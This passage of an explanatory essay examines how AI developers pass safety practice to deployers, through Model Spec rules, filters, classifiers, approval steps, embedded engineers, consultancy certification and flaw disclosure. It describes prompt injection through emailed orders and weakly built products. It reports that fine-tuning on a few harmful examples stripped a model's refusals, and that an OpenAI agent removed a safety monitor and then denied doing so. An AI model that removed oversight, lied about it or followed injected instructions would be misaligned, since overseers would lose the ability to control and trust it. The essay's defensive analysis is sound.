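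The question would be more useful with honest applicants who do not know how to make a toy safe. Once a developer had identified them, it could send them relevant guidance, ask for test results or offer help before the toy went on sale. Closely vetting every customer would be harder to justify, because it would also delay firms with harmless products and be hardest for those with the fewest staff. Developers could avoid much of this delay and extra work by limiting the additional checks to products for children and other high-risk uses.

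### When a toy maker cannot meet the rule

OpenAI has said that toy makers are responsible for keeping children away from unsuitable content. That statement sets a goal for FoloToy without explaining how to reach it. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the safeguards in Alilo's bunny and in a $120 toy panda became less reliable as conversations went on. A toy maker that tried a few short conversations before launch could easily have missed this. To find it, the company would have had to know that long conversations are a risk, hold many of them and judge the answers as a parent would.

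Trying to comply with usage policies is evidently not enough. Common Sense Media (2026) reported in January that 27% of the responses from the AI toys it tested were unsuitable for children, even though all the toys had safeguards. The testers were looking for problems, so the figure probably overstates what a child would hear in ordinary use. Still, it suggests that many toy makers had accepted the need for safeguards but lacked the skill to make them work.

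Suspending a toy maker's access to a model can get a dangerous toy off the shelves, and it gives the maker a strong reason to improve. But it is a poor remedy if the maker lacks the skill to improve, because it may end the relationship with the model developer through which the maker could have learned how. By PIRG's account, FoloToy's audit of itself worked, but Alilo's review did not.

### Customers that are not toy makers

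Toys are an unusual case for judging how developers treat their customers. Many toy makers are small firms that can sign up online, and their products go directly to children. A bank that spends millions on a model is more likely to negotiate its contract, and has lawyers to read the usage policy and engineers to test the system. Anthropic can also tailor its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. PIRG's sign-up test did not examine these arrangements, so it cannot show whether developers vet such customers more carefully or give them better help.

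Terms may differ even among toy makers. OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, in 2025, and Mattel could presumably expect more help from OpenAI than FoloToy got. But The National reported that by December 2025 Mattel had become less enthusiastic about the partnership, so there was no Mattel toy to compare with Kumma.

Enterprise uses may be harder to police than toys in one respect. PIRG could buy Kumma in a shop, question it and publish the answers, but it cannot buy the system a bank uses to assess loans or an employer uses to rank job applicants. If the bank's staff stop reviewing the model's recommendations, the developer will see the same traffic as before and will probably learn of the breach only if someone at the bank reports it or a regulator investigates.

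## Safeguards built into models and platforms

A developer can build safety practices into what it sells, so that toy makers get the protection without each having to learn how to keep a chatbot safe. The clinics' software firm gets a model whose training shapes its behaviour, along with filters that the provider runs. The firm can add its own safety classifiers, and its product starts with default settings for what the assistant may do, what the system records and when a person must give approval. Some of these safeguards work even if nobody at the firm knows about them, but others have to be switched on.

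### Conduct trained into the model

Developers train models to refuse some requests, take care with others, and decide whose instructions to follow when they conflict. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that other frontier developers have begun to publish similar documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

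The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the October 2026 revision and found the ranking essentially unchanged. OpenAI calls its API customers "developers", so the "developer" level below covers the software firm's instructions, including its system prompt.

| Level | Who sets it | At the clinics |
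|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec; nobody can override it | The assistant will not help anyone build a weapon |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds | Extra care with a patient who seems to be a child |
| Developer | The software firm | Offer slots only at the patient's own clinic |
| User | The patient | Reply in Polish |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults that context can override | Do not swear |
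| No authority | Emails, web pages, quoted text and results from tools | An emailed order to cancel everyone's appointments |

The clinics have no level of authority of their own. Their rules have authority only if the software firm writes them into its prompt, and a receptionist who types into the chat has no more authority than a patient.

The bottom row is a defence against prompt injection, but its effect depends on how the firm builds the product. If the assistant fetches an email with a tool, the model should ignore any orders in it. If the firm's code pastes the same email into the user's message as plain text, the model treats those orders as if they came from the patient. A programmer could easily do this without realising that it affects security.

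Below the root and system levels, much of the model's trained behaviour consists of defaults. A firm can override some of them only with explicit instructions, while implicit cues in the context can override others. OpenAI also makes commitments to ChatGPT users that it does not require of its API customers, such as easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It only encourages the software firm to provide this access, so a patient with chest pain has a firmer assurance of getting such information when using ChatGPT than when using the clinics' assistant.

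If the firm writes no instructions, it gets a general-purpose assistant with OpenAI's defaults, provided the model follows them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested for OpenAI how well models follow the Spec, using 596 short conversations covering 225 points in it. In one, the firm instructs the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and the model should write only one even though the user asks for three. An automated grader scored each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

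GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89%, but it was also the grader, which may have helped it. The researchers did check the scoring instructions against human judgements. They tested everyday requests, not deliberate attacks or tasks in which a model acts through tools, and did not weight the results by importance. The clinics therefore cannot read 87% as the share of patients an assistant would handle properly. When OpenAI published the new version of the Spec, it said its models still did not fully reflect it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, noted that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

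### When the instructions run out

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to exercise judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, its API customers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

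The October 2026 Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, describes two mistakes a model can make when interpreting instructions. It can follow them only literally, which makes it least useful in the cases nobody foresaw, or it can privately decide what a person "really" wants, which undermines that person by "substituting its own judgment". OpenAI wants the model to raise facts or consequences the person may have overlooked, ask where necessary, and leave the decision to them. It wants the model to treat API customers' instructions the same way.

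Suppose the software firm has told the assistant to book whichever free slot a patient asks for and not to discuss diagnoses. A patient writes that she has the worst headache of her life, that it came on within seconds, and that she would like an appointment next Thursday. An assistant that followed the firm's instructions literally would book Thursday, while one that overrode her request might book an emergency slot and tell her only afterwards. An assistant that behaved as OpenAI intends would probably tell her that such a headache can need urgent attention, offer her the earliest slot or a member of staff, and let her choose. To do this, it would have to infer that the ban on discussing diagnoses was not meant to prevent such a warning. If the firm anticipated the case, it could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to its prompt.

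OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The model should also avoid revealing private information where it doesn't belong. If a woman has told it that she is pregnant, it should not mention this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. At the clinics, the same principle would apply to a reminder sent to an email address that a whole family shares. The model should also not let what it has inferred about someone from past conversations outweigh an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

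Few people would dispute these examples, which is close to Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec. In many of its new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples do little to show a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict. A harder case for the clinics would be a patient who describes worrying symptoms and begs the assistant not to tell the nurse.

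### Filters that the provider runs

A filter is a separate program that checks text going into or out of the model. It can catch a bad answer that the model's training failed to prevent. OpenAI and Google both offer filters, but a customer that accepts the defaults gets only some of them.

| Safeguard | If the customer does nothing | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Google's core protections | They block severe harms, such as child exploitation | Nothing |
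| Google's adjustable filters | They stay off, for Gemini 2.5 and later models | How much to block in each category |
| OpenAI's moderation service | The application receives no scores | Whether to request scores, and what to do about a high one |
| OpenAI's checks on biology and cybersecurity requests | They run, and can delay or withhold an answer | Whether a suspension over suspected hacking affects one user or everyone |

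Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default because it considers the models safe enough for most uses without them, and it advises customers to change the setting only if their application consistently needs it. This may be right for a tool that summarises contracts, but a toy maker has to know that the filters exist and choose a level of blocking for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks.

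Choosing the filter settings is difficult because the Gemini API filters text based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may get the higher probability, although many people would consider the second more severe. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the default method on Google's cloud platform also takes severity into account. If the software firm moved the assistant there and kept the same settings, different messages could get through.

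Patients also have good reasons to describe injuries, assaults and overdoses, and a clinic needs to hear about them. When one of Google's filters blocks a message, the application gets an error code instead of an answer. Unless the firm has written a reply for the assistant to display when this happens, a patient who urgently needs help may see a blank screen.

OpenAI's moderation service is free, but applications have to request its scores for harmful content. The customer decides whether a high score should lead to removing the text, sending it to a reviewer or acting against the account. The service accepts text and images but not audio, so a talking toy bear or a telephone line would have to convert speech to text first, which would lose a child's frightened tone.

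OpenAI also runs some checks without being asked. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT* explains that these can slow or stop a response, and that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, the coded identifiers that let it block one user instead of a whole organisation.

Organisations should assign these identifiers carefully, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock one that it has blocked for a clear violation on its GPT-5 models. If a tablet in a clinic's waiting room sent the same identifier for everyone, one abusive visitor could lock out every patient who used the tablet afterwards.

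### Classifiers that deployers run themselves

A firm can also download a safety classifier and run it on its own computers. Meta's Llama Guard sorts text into categories of harm, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks text against a policy that the deployer writes. These tools matter most to firms that build on open models, which anyone can download and run, because no provider filters what passes between the model and its users. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models offered through an API, by contrast, come with some built-in protection, such as filters on inputs and outputs. The paper reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024.

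A firm that runs its own classifier can keep it unchanged when the model's developer releases a new version. It can also examine the classifier's scores in detail, which some commercial services do not allow. But no classifier runs by default. The firm must choose one, decide which texts to check, set the score at which to act, and pay for the computing.

The trade-off in setting the threshold is easy to underestimate. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 messages a month, 20 of them attacks, and a classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. It will flag 18 attacks and about 100 innocent messages, so only about 15% of its alarms will be real, and it will miss two attacks. A stricter threshold might catch one of those two, but it would also raise a few hundred more false alarms, each of which would leave a patient waiting for a reply.

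François and colleagues describe a young market whose tools duplicate one another and often do not work together, which makes them slower and more expensive to adopt. They also found too few multilingual tests and limited defences against prompt injection in agents.

### Permissions, logs and approval

Filters check text, so they can miss harm done by an assistant that can take actions. For example, a filter would not flag "Cancel the 9.40 appointment", but carrying out that instruction could harm someone who needs the appointment.

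A model accessed through an API can use only the tools that the application offers it. If the software firm connects none, the assistant can discuss appointments but cannot change them, so the default here is safe. If the firm connects its booking tool, the model can write a request to cancel, which the firm's code then carries out. An approval step, such as the receptionist's check on cancellations, should come between the request and the cancellation. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards do not provide this step, since OpenAI treats the review of tool use within an application as a separate matter.

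The model's training gives some protection even if the firm forgets this step. OpenAI wants its models to control the side effects of their actions and to tell people about them. In October 2026, however, it moved this principle from the root level, where nobody could override it, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can. Mowshowitz regretted the change. A firm that writes "never ask for confirmation" into its prompt to stop the assistant's questions may unintentionally switch off some of this protection too.

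Developers set restrictive defaults for some products that could do great damage. OpenAI tells customers of GPT-6 Cyber to set up a list of permitted network addresses before they send any requests. GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for the life sciences, is off by default in companies' workspaces, and administrators have to enable access for approved researchers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A booking assistant would hardly justify such precautions, but having tools that delete or send things off by default would be little trouble for most customers.

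Default settings also limit the safety records a firm receives. Google's cloud platform returns no safety ratings with the model's answers when its adjustable filters are off, and OpenAI returns moderation scores only on request. A firm that had accepted these defaults would have to investigate an incident using whatever other records it had saved.

Even a model's name can act as a default. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that the name "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT and that OpenAI will regularly replace the model behind it. OpenAI recommends the GPT-6.2 family for products in use. If a firm chose "chat-latest" to avoid the work of upgrading, its assistant's behaviour could change on dates the firm did not choose.

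### How many deployers use the safeguards

There is little public evidence of how many customers use these safeguards. Google could presumably count the customers who have turned on its filters, and OpenAI those who send identifiers, but their documentation does not include these figures. The nearest thing to a census is an analysis of agent tools that the security company Astrix published in October 2025. It covered more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, the small programs that connect AI models to other software. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access that can be withdrawn, while more than half relied on less secure long-lived keys or passwords. Astrix sells protection against this sort of weakness, and much of the published code it examined may never have run in a business.

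There is even less evidence that defaults change what AI deployers do more than advice would. The best-known comparison comes from ordinary cybersecurity and is only an analogy. Criminals used to email files containing malicious macros, which are small programs inside documents. For years Microsoft Office showed a warning next to a button that enabled the macros anyway, so criminals wrote "click Enable Content" in the document. In October 2021 Microsoft announced restrictions on an older type of macro, and in February 2022 it announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. The security company Proofpoint found that criminals' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022.

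Over the same period, attackers' use of other kinds of attachment, such as disk images and shortcut files, rose by nearly 175%. The new default blocked macros much more effectively than the warning had, but many attackers switched to other methods. Proofpoint counted what attackers sent, not how many people they harmed. An AI safeguard also has to handle more varied cases than Office did, because a macro is much the same in every office, whereas an answer that is dangerous in a children's toy may be sensible in a clinic.

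### What a supplied safeguard cannot do

That variety is the main reason a general safeguard falls short. Google's filters have a category for hate speech but none for underestimating the urgency of a stroke, so they would not catch an assistant that politely puts an urgent patient at the back of the queue. Developers can make safeguards more specific. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released versions of its models configured for healthcare, which can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find if the application has web search enabled. OpenAI says they do not replace professional medical judgment. The software firm also still has to supply local details, such as that one of the clinics has no doctor on Friday afternoons, but it will have more time to do so if it does not have to build a hate speech filter as well.

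A firm may also damage a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the firm's own examples, such as a few thousand of the clinics' past conversations. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, largely removed its refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened them, but less. The models they tested are now old, and developers have had three years to respond. But a firm that fine-tunes a model would still be wise to repeat its safety tests afterwards, because the developer's published results describe the model before fine-tuning. It can also keep a filter outside the model, which fine-tuning will not alter, or try to get the behaviour it wants through the prompt alone.

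The third danger is that people check less carefully once they trust a safeguard. Suppose the assistant makes 100 bad rankings in a year, and a nurse who checks every ranking catches 90 of them. The clinics then add a filter that stops 80 of the 100 before she sees them. If she stays as alert as before, she misses two of the remaining 20. If she comes to trust the filter and catches only 40% of the bad rankings that reach her, she misses 12, which is worse for patients than the 10 she missed working alone. The filter reduces the number of missed errors only if she still catches more than half of those that reach her.

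She might fall below that even if she is just as careful, because the filter will tend to catch the obvious mistakes and leave her the subtle ones. The filter is still worth using, since at its best it cuts the missed errors from ten to two, but the clinics have to measure the filter and the nurse together. They could add a few known errors to her queue each month, with her agreement, and count how many she finds.

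## Embedded engineers, consultancies and certification

Whoever adds known errors to the nurse's queue has to choose errors that resemble the real ones, decide how many to add, and judge what a low score means. Someone who has run such a test before will do this faster and better than someone who has only read about it. Developers therefore also pass on practice through people. They send engineers to work inside customers' organisations, recruit consultancies to install their models, and certify individuals who pass their exams.

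Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, later described a similar case in physics. Russian researchers had measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, and Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the result. A group in Glasgow succeeded after working alongside a visitor from Moscow. Collins attributed part of the delay to tacit knowledge, but he also thought a small addition to the written reports would have helped.

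Working side by side helps because neither person has to know in advance what the other is missing. For example, an engineer who spent a morning at a clinic's front desk might see the receptionist approve a whole batch of cancellations just before lunch, something neither of them would have thought to bring up. The engineer could also correct a mistake as it happened, which a safety guide cannot do.

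### From diagnosis to a running system

A forward-deployed engineer is employed by a supplier but works inside a customer's organisation to build and install a system. The data-analysis company Palantir made the role well known. In May 2026 OpenAI set up a separate business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI owns most of the business and controls it, in partnership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (firms that connect a customer's computer systems) (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm that has worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. Tomoro's roughly 150 engineers and deployment specialists would give the new company an experienced staff.

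An engagement typically starts with a diagnostic, in which the engineers look for where AI could create the most value. At a large hospital group, these areas might be discharge letters, billing and appointments. The engineers then choose a few workflows with the group's leaders and operating teams. If they choose appointments, they design, build, test and launch a booking system inside the organisation, connecting OpenAI's models to the hospitals' data, tools, controls and procedures.

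Safety practice is most likely to pass to the customer during that building work, when somebody has to decide whether the assistant can cancel appointments and how the code passes emails to the model. A hospital programmer who helps make those decisions, and watches the visiting engineers test their own system by attacking it, will be better able to run the next test alone.

OpenAI does not explain how its engineers handle such decisions. Its account of the diagnostic mentions value but not harm, and describes no point at which the team might advise a customer to leave a process alone. Many engineers would raise these concerns anyway, but a hospital group would be wise to require this in the contract. For example, the contract could require a list, before anyone chooses between the proposed systems, of the ways each could hurt a patient.

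Other suppliers offer comparable help. Anthropic has an Applied AI team that works with customers. Amazon opened its Generative AI Innovation Center in 2023 with $100 million to pair customers with its scientists and engineers. Microsoft's Industry Solutions Engineering group writes software with customers' developers and publishes its working methods in an open playbook, so small firms that never work with the group can still learn some of what its engineers know.

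### What the engineers take back

Embedded engineers can also tell a developer things its own records do not show. An engineer working in a hospital, for example, may notice that nurses have stopped reading the assistant's rankings. She could supply some of the information about use that IBM and Writer say they lack.

The Deployment Company is meant to operate as an extension of OpenAI and keep customers in contact with OpenAI's research and product teams. It expects to use what its engineers learn to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and carry them to other organisations. This would probably begin with a one-off fix. An engineer at a hospital might write a small program that holds each cancellation until a person approves it. A colleague might then need the same thing at an insurer, and after the third or fourth request the product team would build it into the platform. Customers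 without an embedded engineer, such as the clinics' software firm, could then switch it on too.

Embedded engineers can pass on some lessons more easily than others. An approval step works the same way in a hospital and an insurer, but the discovery that a model underrates patients who apologise for wasting the doctor's time matters mostly in medicine. Because that discovery came from patients' private conversations, the hospital may forbid the engineer to repeat it. She may also hesitate to report that her host is breaking OpenAI's usage policy, since the host would stop inviting her to meetings. In its launch announcement, OpenAI mentions sharing solutions that worked but not sharing failures. Formal flaw reports may be a better channel for those.

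### Consultancies as go-betweens

No developer has enough engineers for every large customer. In February 2026 OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with four consultancies to install Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini* (2026), McKinsey and BCG mainly help a client's leaders decide where and how to use agents, while Accenture and Capgemini do more of the technical work of connecting agents to data and existing systems. OpenAI's engineers work alongside all four firms.

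Each consultancy is building teams that will earn certification on OpenAI's technology. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), in return they get technical resources, advance knowledge of OpenAI's plans, and access to its product and research staff. A consultant puzzled by a model's behaviour may therefore be able to ask someone who helped build it, while the clinics' software firm would have to rely on the documentation.

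Knowledge that reaches a client in this way must pass first from the developer to the consultant and then from the consultant to the client. None of Collins's laser builders learned from an intermediary who had not built a laser. A consultant who has spent six months working on a live system beside OpenAI's engineers has comparable experience, but a colleague who has only taken the course does not. Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) similarly describes the best partners as using its newest models in their own work before offering them to clients. Deloitte is making Claude available to 470,000 people, and Cognizant has given it to roughly 350,000. This will teach consultants a good deal about how Claude behaves, but using it to draft slides will not teach them how it ranks chest pains.

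Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network in March 2026 with $100 million for training, technical support and shared marketing. By early June, more than 40,000 firms had applied to join and more than 10,000 consultants had earned a certificate. By late August, more than 36,000 consultants at more than 1,300 organisations were certified, according to Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work*. Ten of the largest firms have together promised 200,000 certifications, including 50,000 at Accenture and 30,000 at PwC.

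Since June, Anthropic has sorted consultancies into tiers, which a customer can look up in a public directory.

| Tier | Certified staff | Customers using Claude in production | Public customer stories | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 in the past 12 months | 1 | None listed |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 | None listed |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 | A joint business plan with named executive sponsors |

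The numbers are minimums and are the same for firms of any size. A certified employee counts only if their certificate is current and they have used Claude in the past 90 days.

### What earns a firm its tier

None of these criteria measures safety directly. A consultancy that installs a careful triage assistant gets the same credit as one that installs a careless one, provided both go live. A consultant who advises the clinics not to automate triage at all may have given them the best advice, but her firm gets no deployment to count or customer story to publish.

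The criteria give some indirect protection. A customer is unlikely to praise a consultancy in public after a serious failure, and a firm needs customers who are still willing to use what it built. But a satisfied customer may not know how well its assistant performs. The clinics could spend months honestly praising the shorter queues before anyone noticed a missed emergency. A firm that no longer meets the requirements also keeps its tier until the annual review on 31 December, with narrow exceptions. It then loses the tier only after 90 days' notice and a chance to catch up.

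The tiers do not simply rank skill either. An interviewee in CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives* said that the difference between them was not necessarily proficiency, and mentioned reach and the ability to form relationships. A clinic that chose a Global Premier firm over a Select one would be hiring a larger practice, but could not tell from the tier whether the staff it was sent were more skilled.

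Anthropic keeps some of its more detailed rules in a Program Guide, which may include a safety condition. When it announced the tiers, it directed readers to its partner page for the detailed requirements. In late November 2026, however, the *Claude Partner Network* page listed neither the tier requirements nor the guide, so a buyer could not use it to check for a safety condition.

Anthropic could add a safety criterion, but counting incidents against consultancies would give them a reason not to report incidents. A better criterion might be the number of deployments in which the firm attacked the system before launch, kept the results and gave them to the customer. Even a firm that did this badly would need at least one person to learn how.

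### Who pays the adviser

Developers also recruit consultancies to sell their models. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said the company turned to consultancies because they already have deep relationships with the businesses it wants to reach, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies*. Business customers brought in about 40% of OpenAI's revenue in January 2026, and its finance chief expected the share to approach half by the end of the year.

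Anthropic keeps a firm's tier separate from the rewards for bringing in new business, so a consultancy can reach the top tier without referring any customers. Channel Dive reported that partners can earn referral credits and that their online hub shows them revenue, contract value and commissions every day. McKinsey and Capgemini have a different interest in OpenAI's success, because both invested in the Deployment Company as well as joining the Frontier Alliances.

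Anthropic acknowledges the conflict of interest in its *Claude Partner Network Agreement*. Under the agreement, a partner that recommends Claude to a public body should not let benefits from Anthropic influence the recommendation, and must disclose those benefits in writing before using them for that client's project. A public hospital would therefore be told about the benefits, but a private clinic chain should ask about them early, because commissions are most likely to affect the first decision, whether to use a model for the job at all.

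Advice from a supplier's engineers can still be sound when the supplier has a sales incentive. They often know the most about how its model fails, and a developer that hopes to keep a hospital group as a customer for ten years has good reason to prevent a disaster in the first year. But that incentive will mainly discourage failures that the customer would notice.

### What the exams cover

Anthropic offers four certificates, each with a supervised exam that requires proof of identity. An official guide defines the scope of each exam. Educative's *What This Exam Tests* and Tutorials Dojo's *CCAR-P Claude Certified Architect Professional Study Guide* (2026), both from companies that sell preparation courses, give the same topic weights for the most advanced exam, including 14% for governance, safety and risk management. Educative attributes its exam details to version 1.0 of the official guide,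 in force from July 2026. The weights for the other three exams come only from Tutorials Dojo, in *CCDV-F Claude Certified Developer Foundations Study Guide* (2026), *How to Book the Claude Certified Architect* and its guide to the Associate exam.

| Exam | Full price | Section closest to safety | Section closest to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate – Foundations, for anyone working on Claude projects | $99 | Governance, risk and responsible use, 15% | Output evaluation and validation, 21% |
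| Developer – Foundations, for engineers building applications | $125 | Security and safety, 8.1% | Evaluation, testing and debugging, 2.6% |
| Architect – Foundations, for designers of agent systems | $125 | No section named for it | Context management and reliability, 15% |
| Architect – Professional, for designers of large deployments | $175 | Governance, safety and risk management, 14% | Evaluation, testing and optimisation, 16% |

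The professional exam has 63 scored questions, so 14% is about nine. A candidate who got all nine wrong could still answer the other 86% correctly. No section has its own pass mark, so whether that would be enough to pass depends on how the examiners convert answers into a scaled score.

The developer exam is the most surprising, because testing makes up only 2.6% of it, or one or two questions if the exam is about as long as the professional one. The clinics' security depends on a programmer who knows not to paste a stranger's email into the patient's message, and on someone who can build a test to measure how often the assistant underrates a symptom. The topics Tutorials Dojo lists under testing cover tracing errors in an application and don't include measuring how often its answers could hurt someone.

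The exams cover more safety than their section titles suggest. Prompt injection falls under security in the developer exam, but limiting an agent's permissions falls under integration in the professional one. Educative gives a sample question about a support agent that can read tickets, draft replies, issue refunds and delete accounts, although the staff need only the first two. The candidate chooses between logging the dangerous actions, asking for confirmation, switching to a larger model and removing the two unneeded tools. The right answer is to remove the tools, because a confirmation step leaves the danger in place. The same reasoning suggests that the clinics should ask whether their assistant needs to propose cancellations at all before asking how many bad ones a receptionist catches.

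The Architect – Foundations exam also covers safeguards, though no section is named for them. According to jc-aiwiki's *Official exam guide*, a third party's transcription of Anthropic's guide, candidates must know that instructions in a prompt will sometimes fail. If an agent must verify a customer's identity before paying a refund, for example, the programmer should write code that blocks the refund until the check is complete. Candidates must also know when an agent should hand a case to a person. This is sound safety practice and more specific than most of what OpenAI and Google publish in their general guides.

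Amazon seems to give the subject more weight. MindMesh Academy's *AI Safety, Security, and Governance* (2026), an unofficial study guide, puts the subject at 20% of Amazon's exam for generative AI developers. That section includes protecting stored data, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

A two-hour multiple-choice exam can show that a consultant recognises the right answer among four or five, but not that she would notice the problem in a busy clinic without being given the options. Educative reports that the professional exam is meant for people with at least three years in systems architecture and six months with a model in production, but that this experience is only recommended. Anthropic tells customers that a certificate establishes that its holder has demonstrated the skills the role demands, but tells candidates in its *Certification policies* that it "isn't a guarantee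 of your skills". The second description is closer to what the exam can support.

Anthropic's certificates expire after 12 months. Holders can renew them by passing a free, open-book online assessment with unlimited attempts. This is a reasonable way to get people to read about what has changed, but it is a weak test of whether they understood it.

### After the engineers leave

A certificate belongs to the person who earned it, so when she changes jobs she takes it with her, along with much of what she knows about particular clients. Suppose the consultant who set up the clinics' assistant read 300 old messages to choose the score at which its filter raises an alarm, and then joined another firm. The setting would remain, but a year later perhaps nobody would remember why she chose it or dare to change it.

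Good handover reduces this loss. The professional exam includes documentation and handoff in a section worth 14%, the same as safety. The clinics should also ask for the 300 messages and her verdict on each, so they can repeat the test on a new model. Ideally, one of their own staff would sit with her while she judges the messages, because some of her verdicts will rest on reasons she doesn't write down.

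That employee could not take Anthropic's exam afterwards, because Anthropic certifies only people who work for organisations in its partner network, not its customers' staff. The software firm could apply to join, and membership is free, but new members have to commit to having at least ten certified people. Most firms could afford the $1,250 that ten developer exams would cost at full price, but a firm with six employees could not meet the condition.

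Embedded engineers are even scarcer. OpenAI says that more than a million businesses have adopted its products, which is over 6,600 for each of Tomoro's roughly 150 specialists. The Deployment Company has money to hire many more, but it describes its customers as organisations with complex problems in demanding environments, and few clinics with a booking assistant will fit that description. The consultancy EPAM plans to have more than 10,000 Claude-certified architects, of whom 250 will be specialised forward-deployed engineers. Small deployers are therefore likely to benefit mainly indirectly, when something an engineer built for a bank becomes a feature that anyone can use.

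Large customers have the opposite problem, because help from a supplier can make it hard to leave. OpenAI promotes the fact that its engineers build for where its models are headed. A hospital group with a system designed around OpenAI's future products would find it expensive to move to Claude or Gemini, even if one of them proved safer for its patients. A consultancy may give the group more choice. Quinn points out in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four of OpenAI's alliance partners had earlier made deals with its rivals. The group would still depend on an outside adviser, but one that could compare suppliers.

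Some companies keep the expertise in-house. In 2024, Uber's engineers described an internal gateway that gives the company's teams access to models from OpenAI and Google and to models on Uber's own servers. The gateway removes personal data from prompts before they go to an outside supplier, so teams building new tools do not have to design this protection themselves. The people who understand the gateway work for Uber and can improve it after each mistake, and their work carries over when the company changes models.

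Uber's example eases the worry about dependence more than the worry about reach. The company had run its own machine-learning platform for years before it built the gateway, so it had the in-house knowledge to use what outsiders published. Hospital groups and banks could copy the arrangement on a smaller scale, perhaps with a supplier's engineers to help them start and a contract that pays those engineers to train their replacements. The clinics could not, but their software firm might do something similar for all its customers.

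### Whether deployments become safer

OpenAI and Anthropic give figures for money, staff, customers and certificates when they announce their programmes. Neither cites a study of whether systems built with embedded engineers, or by certified consultants, harm fewer people than systems built without them. The case for these arrangements rests mostly on what is known about tacit knowledge in other fields, and on the plausible idea that experienced people make fewer mistakes.

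Evidence from medicine is mildly encouraging for certification. In 2002, Lisa Sharp and colleagues reviewed the research on doctors' specialty certification and found 33 relevant results in 13 papers. Certified doctors had better clinical outcomes in 16 results and worse ones in three, and 14 showed no association. But those doctors had also completed years of supervised training, whereas a consultant can take any of Anthropic's exams without having deployed anything.

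It would be difficult to measure fairly how embedded engineers affect AI deployments, because organisations that hire a developer's engineers tend to be richer and to attempt harder projects than those that do not. Comparing the two groups could make the engineers look more or less effective than they are. If more customers wanted engineers than a developer could supply, the developer could choose at random which customers received them first, then compare the rate of harmful errors in both groups before the second group received theirs. It should measure the first group again six months after the engineers left, to find out how much of their practice the customers had kept.

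## Sharing lessons from incidents and discovered flaws

Developers need to share newly discovered flaws quickly. If a developer finds that its model follows instructions hidden in calendar invitations, the clinics' software firm needs to know within a day, so that it can stop the assistant from reading invitations until there is a fix. Most of the advice from a safety guide or an embedded engineer, such as giving an assistant only the permissions it needs, is less urgent and will still be useful next year.

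Urgent information is harder to share than standing advice because it can also help attackers. Security researchers usually tell only the people who can fix a flaw at first, and publish the details later. The software industry's convention, which Anthropic follows, is to wait 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing, or about 45 days after a fix if the flaw is fixed sooner.

The delay also prevents firms that use flawed software from taking precautions, because they don't know about the flaws. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Fixes were available for the five flaws that the researchers had identified publicly, but many of those they had reported privately were still unfixed in late November.

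### Who tells whom

News of a failure can take four routes, and each leaves somebody out.

| Route | What passes along it | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to developer | Ways of attacking models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities | Deployers, and developers outside the group |
| Developer to selected partners | Early access to a powerful model, and to what others have learned from using it | Organisations that the developer considers less critical |
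| Developer to all customers | Public reports, notices and fixes, often after a delay | In practice, customers with nobody to read them or act on them |
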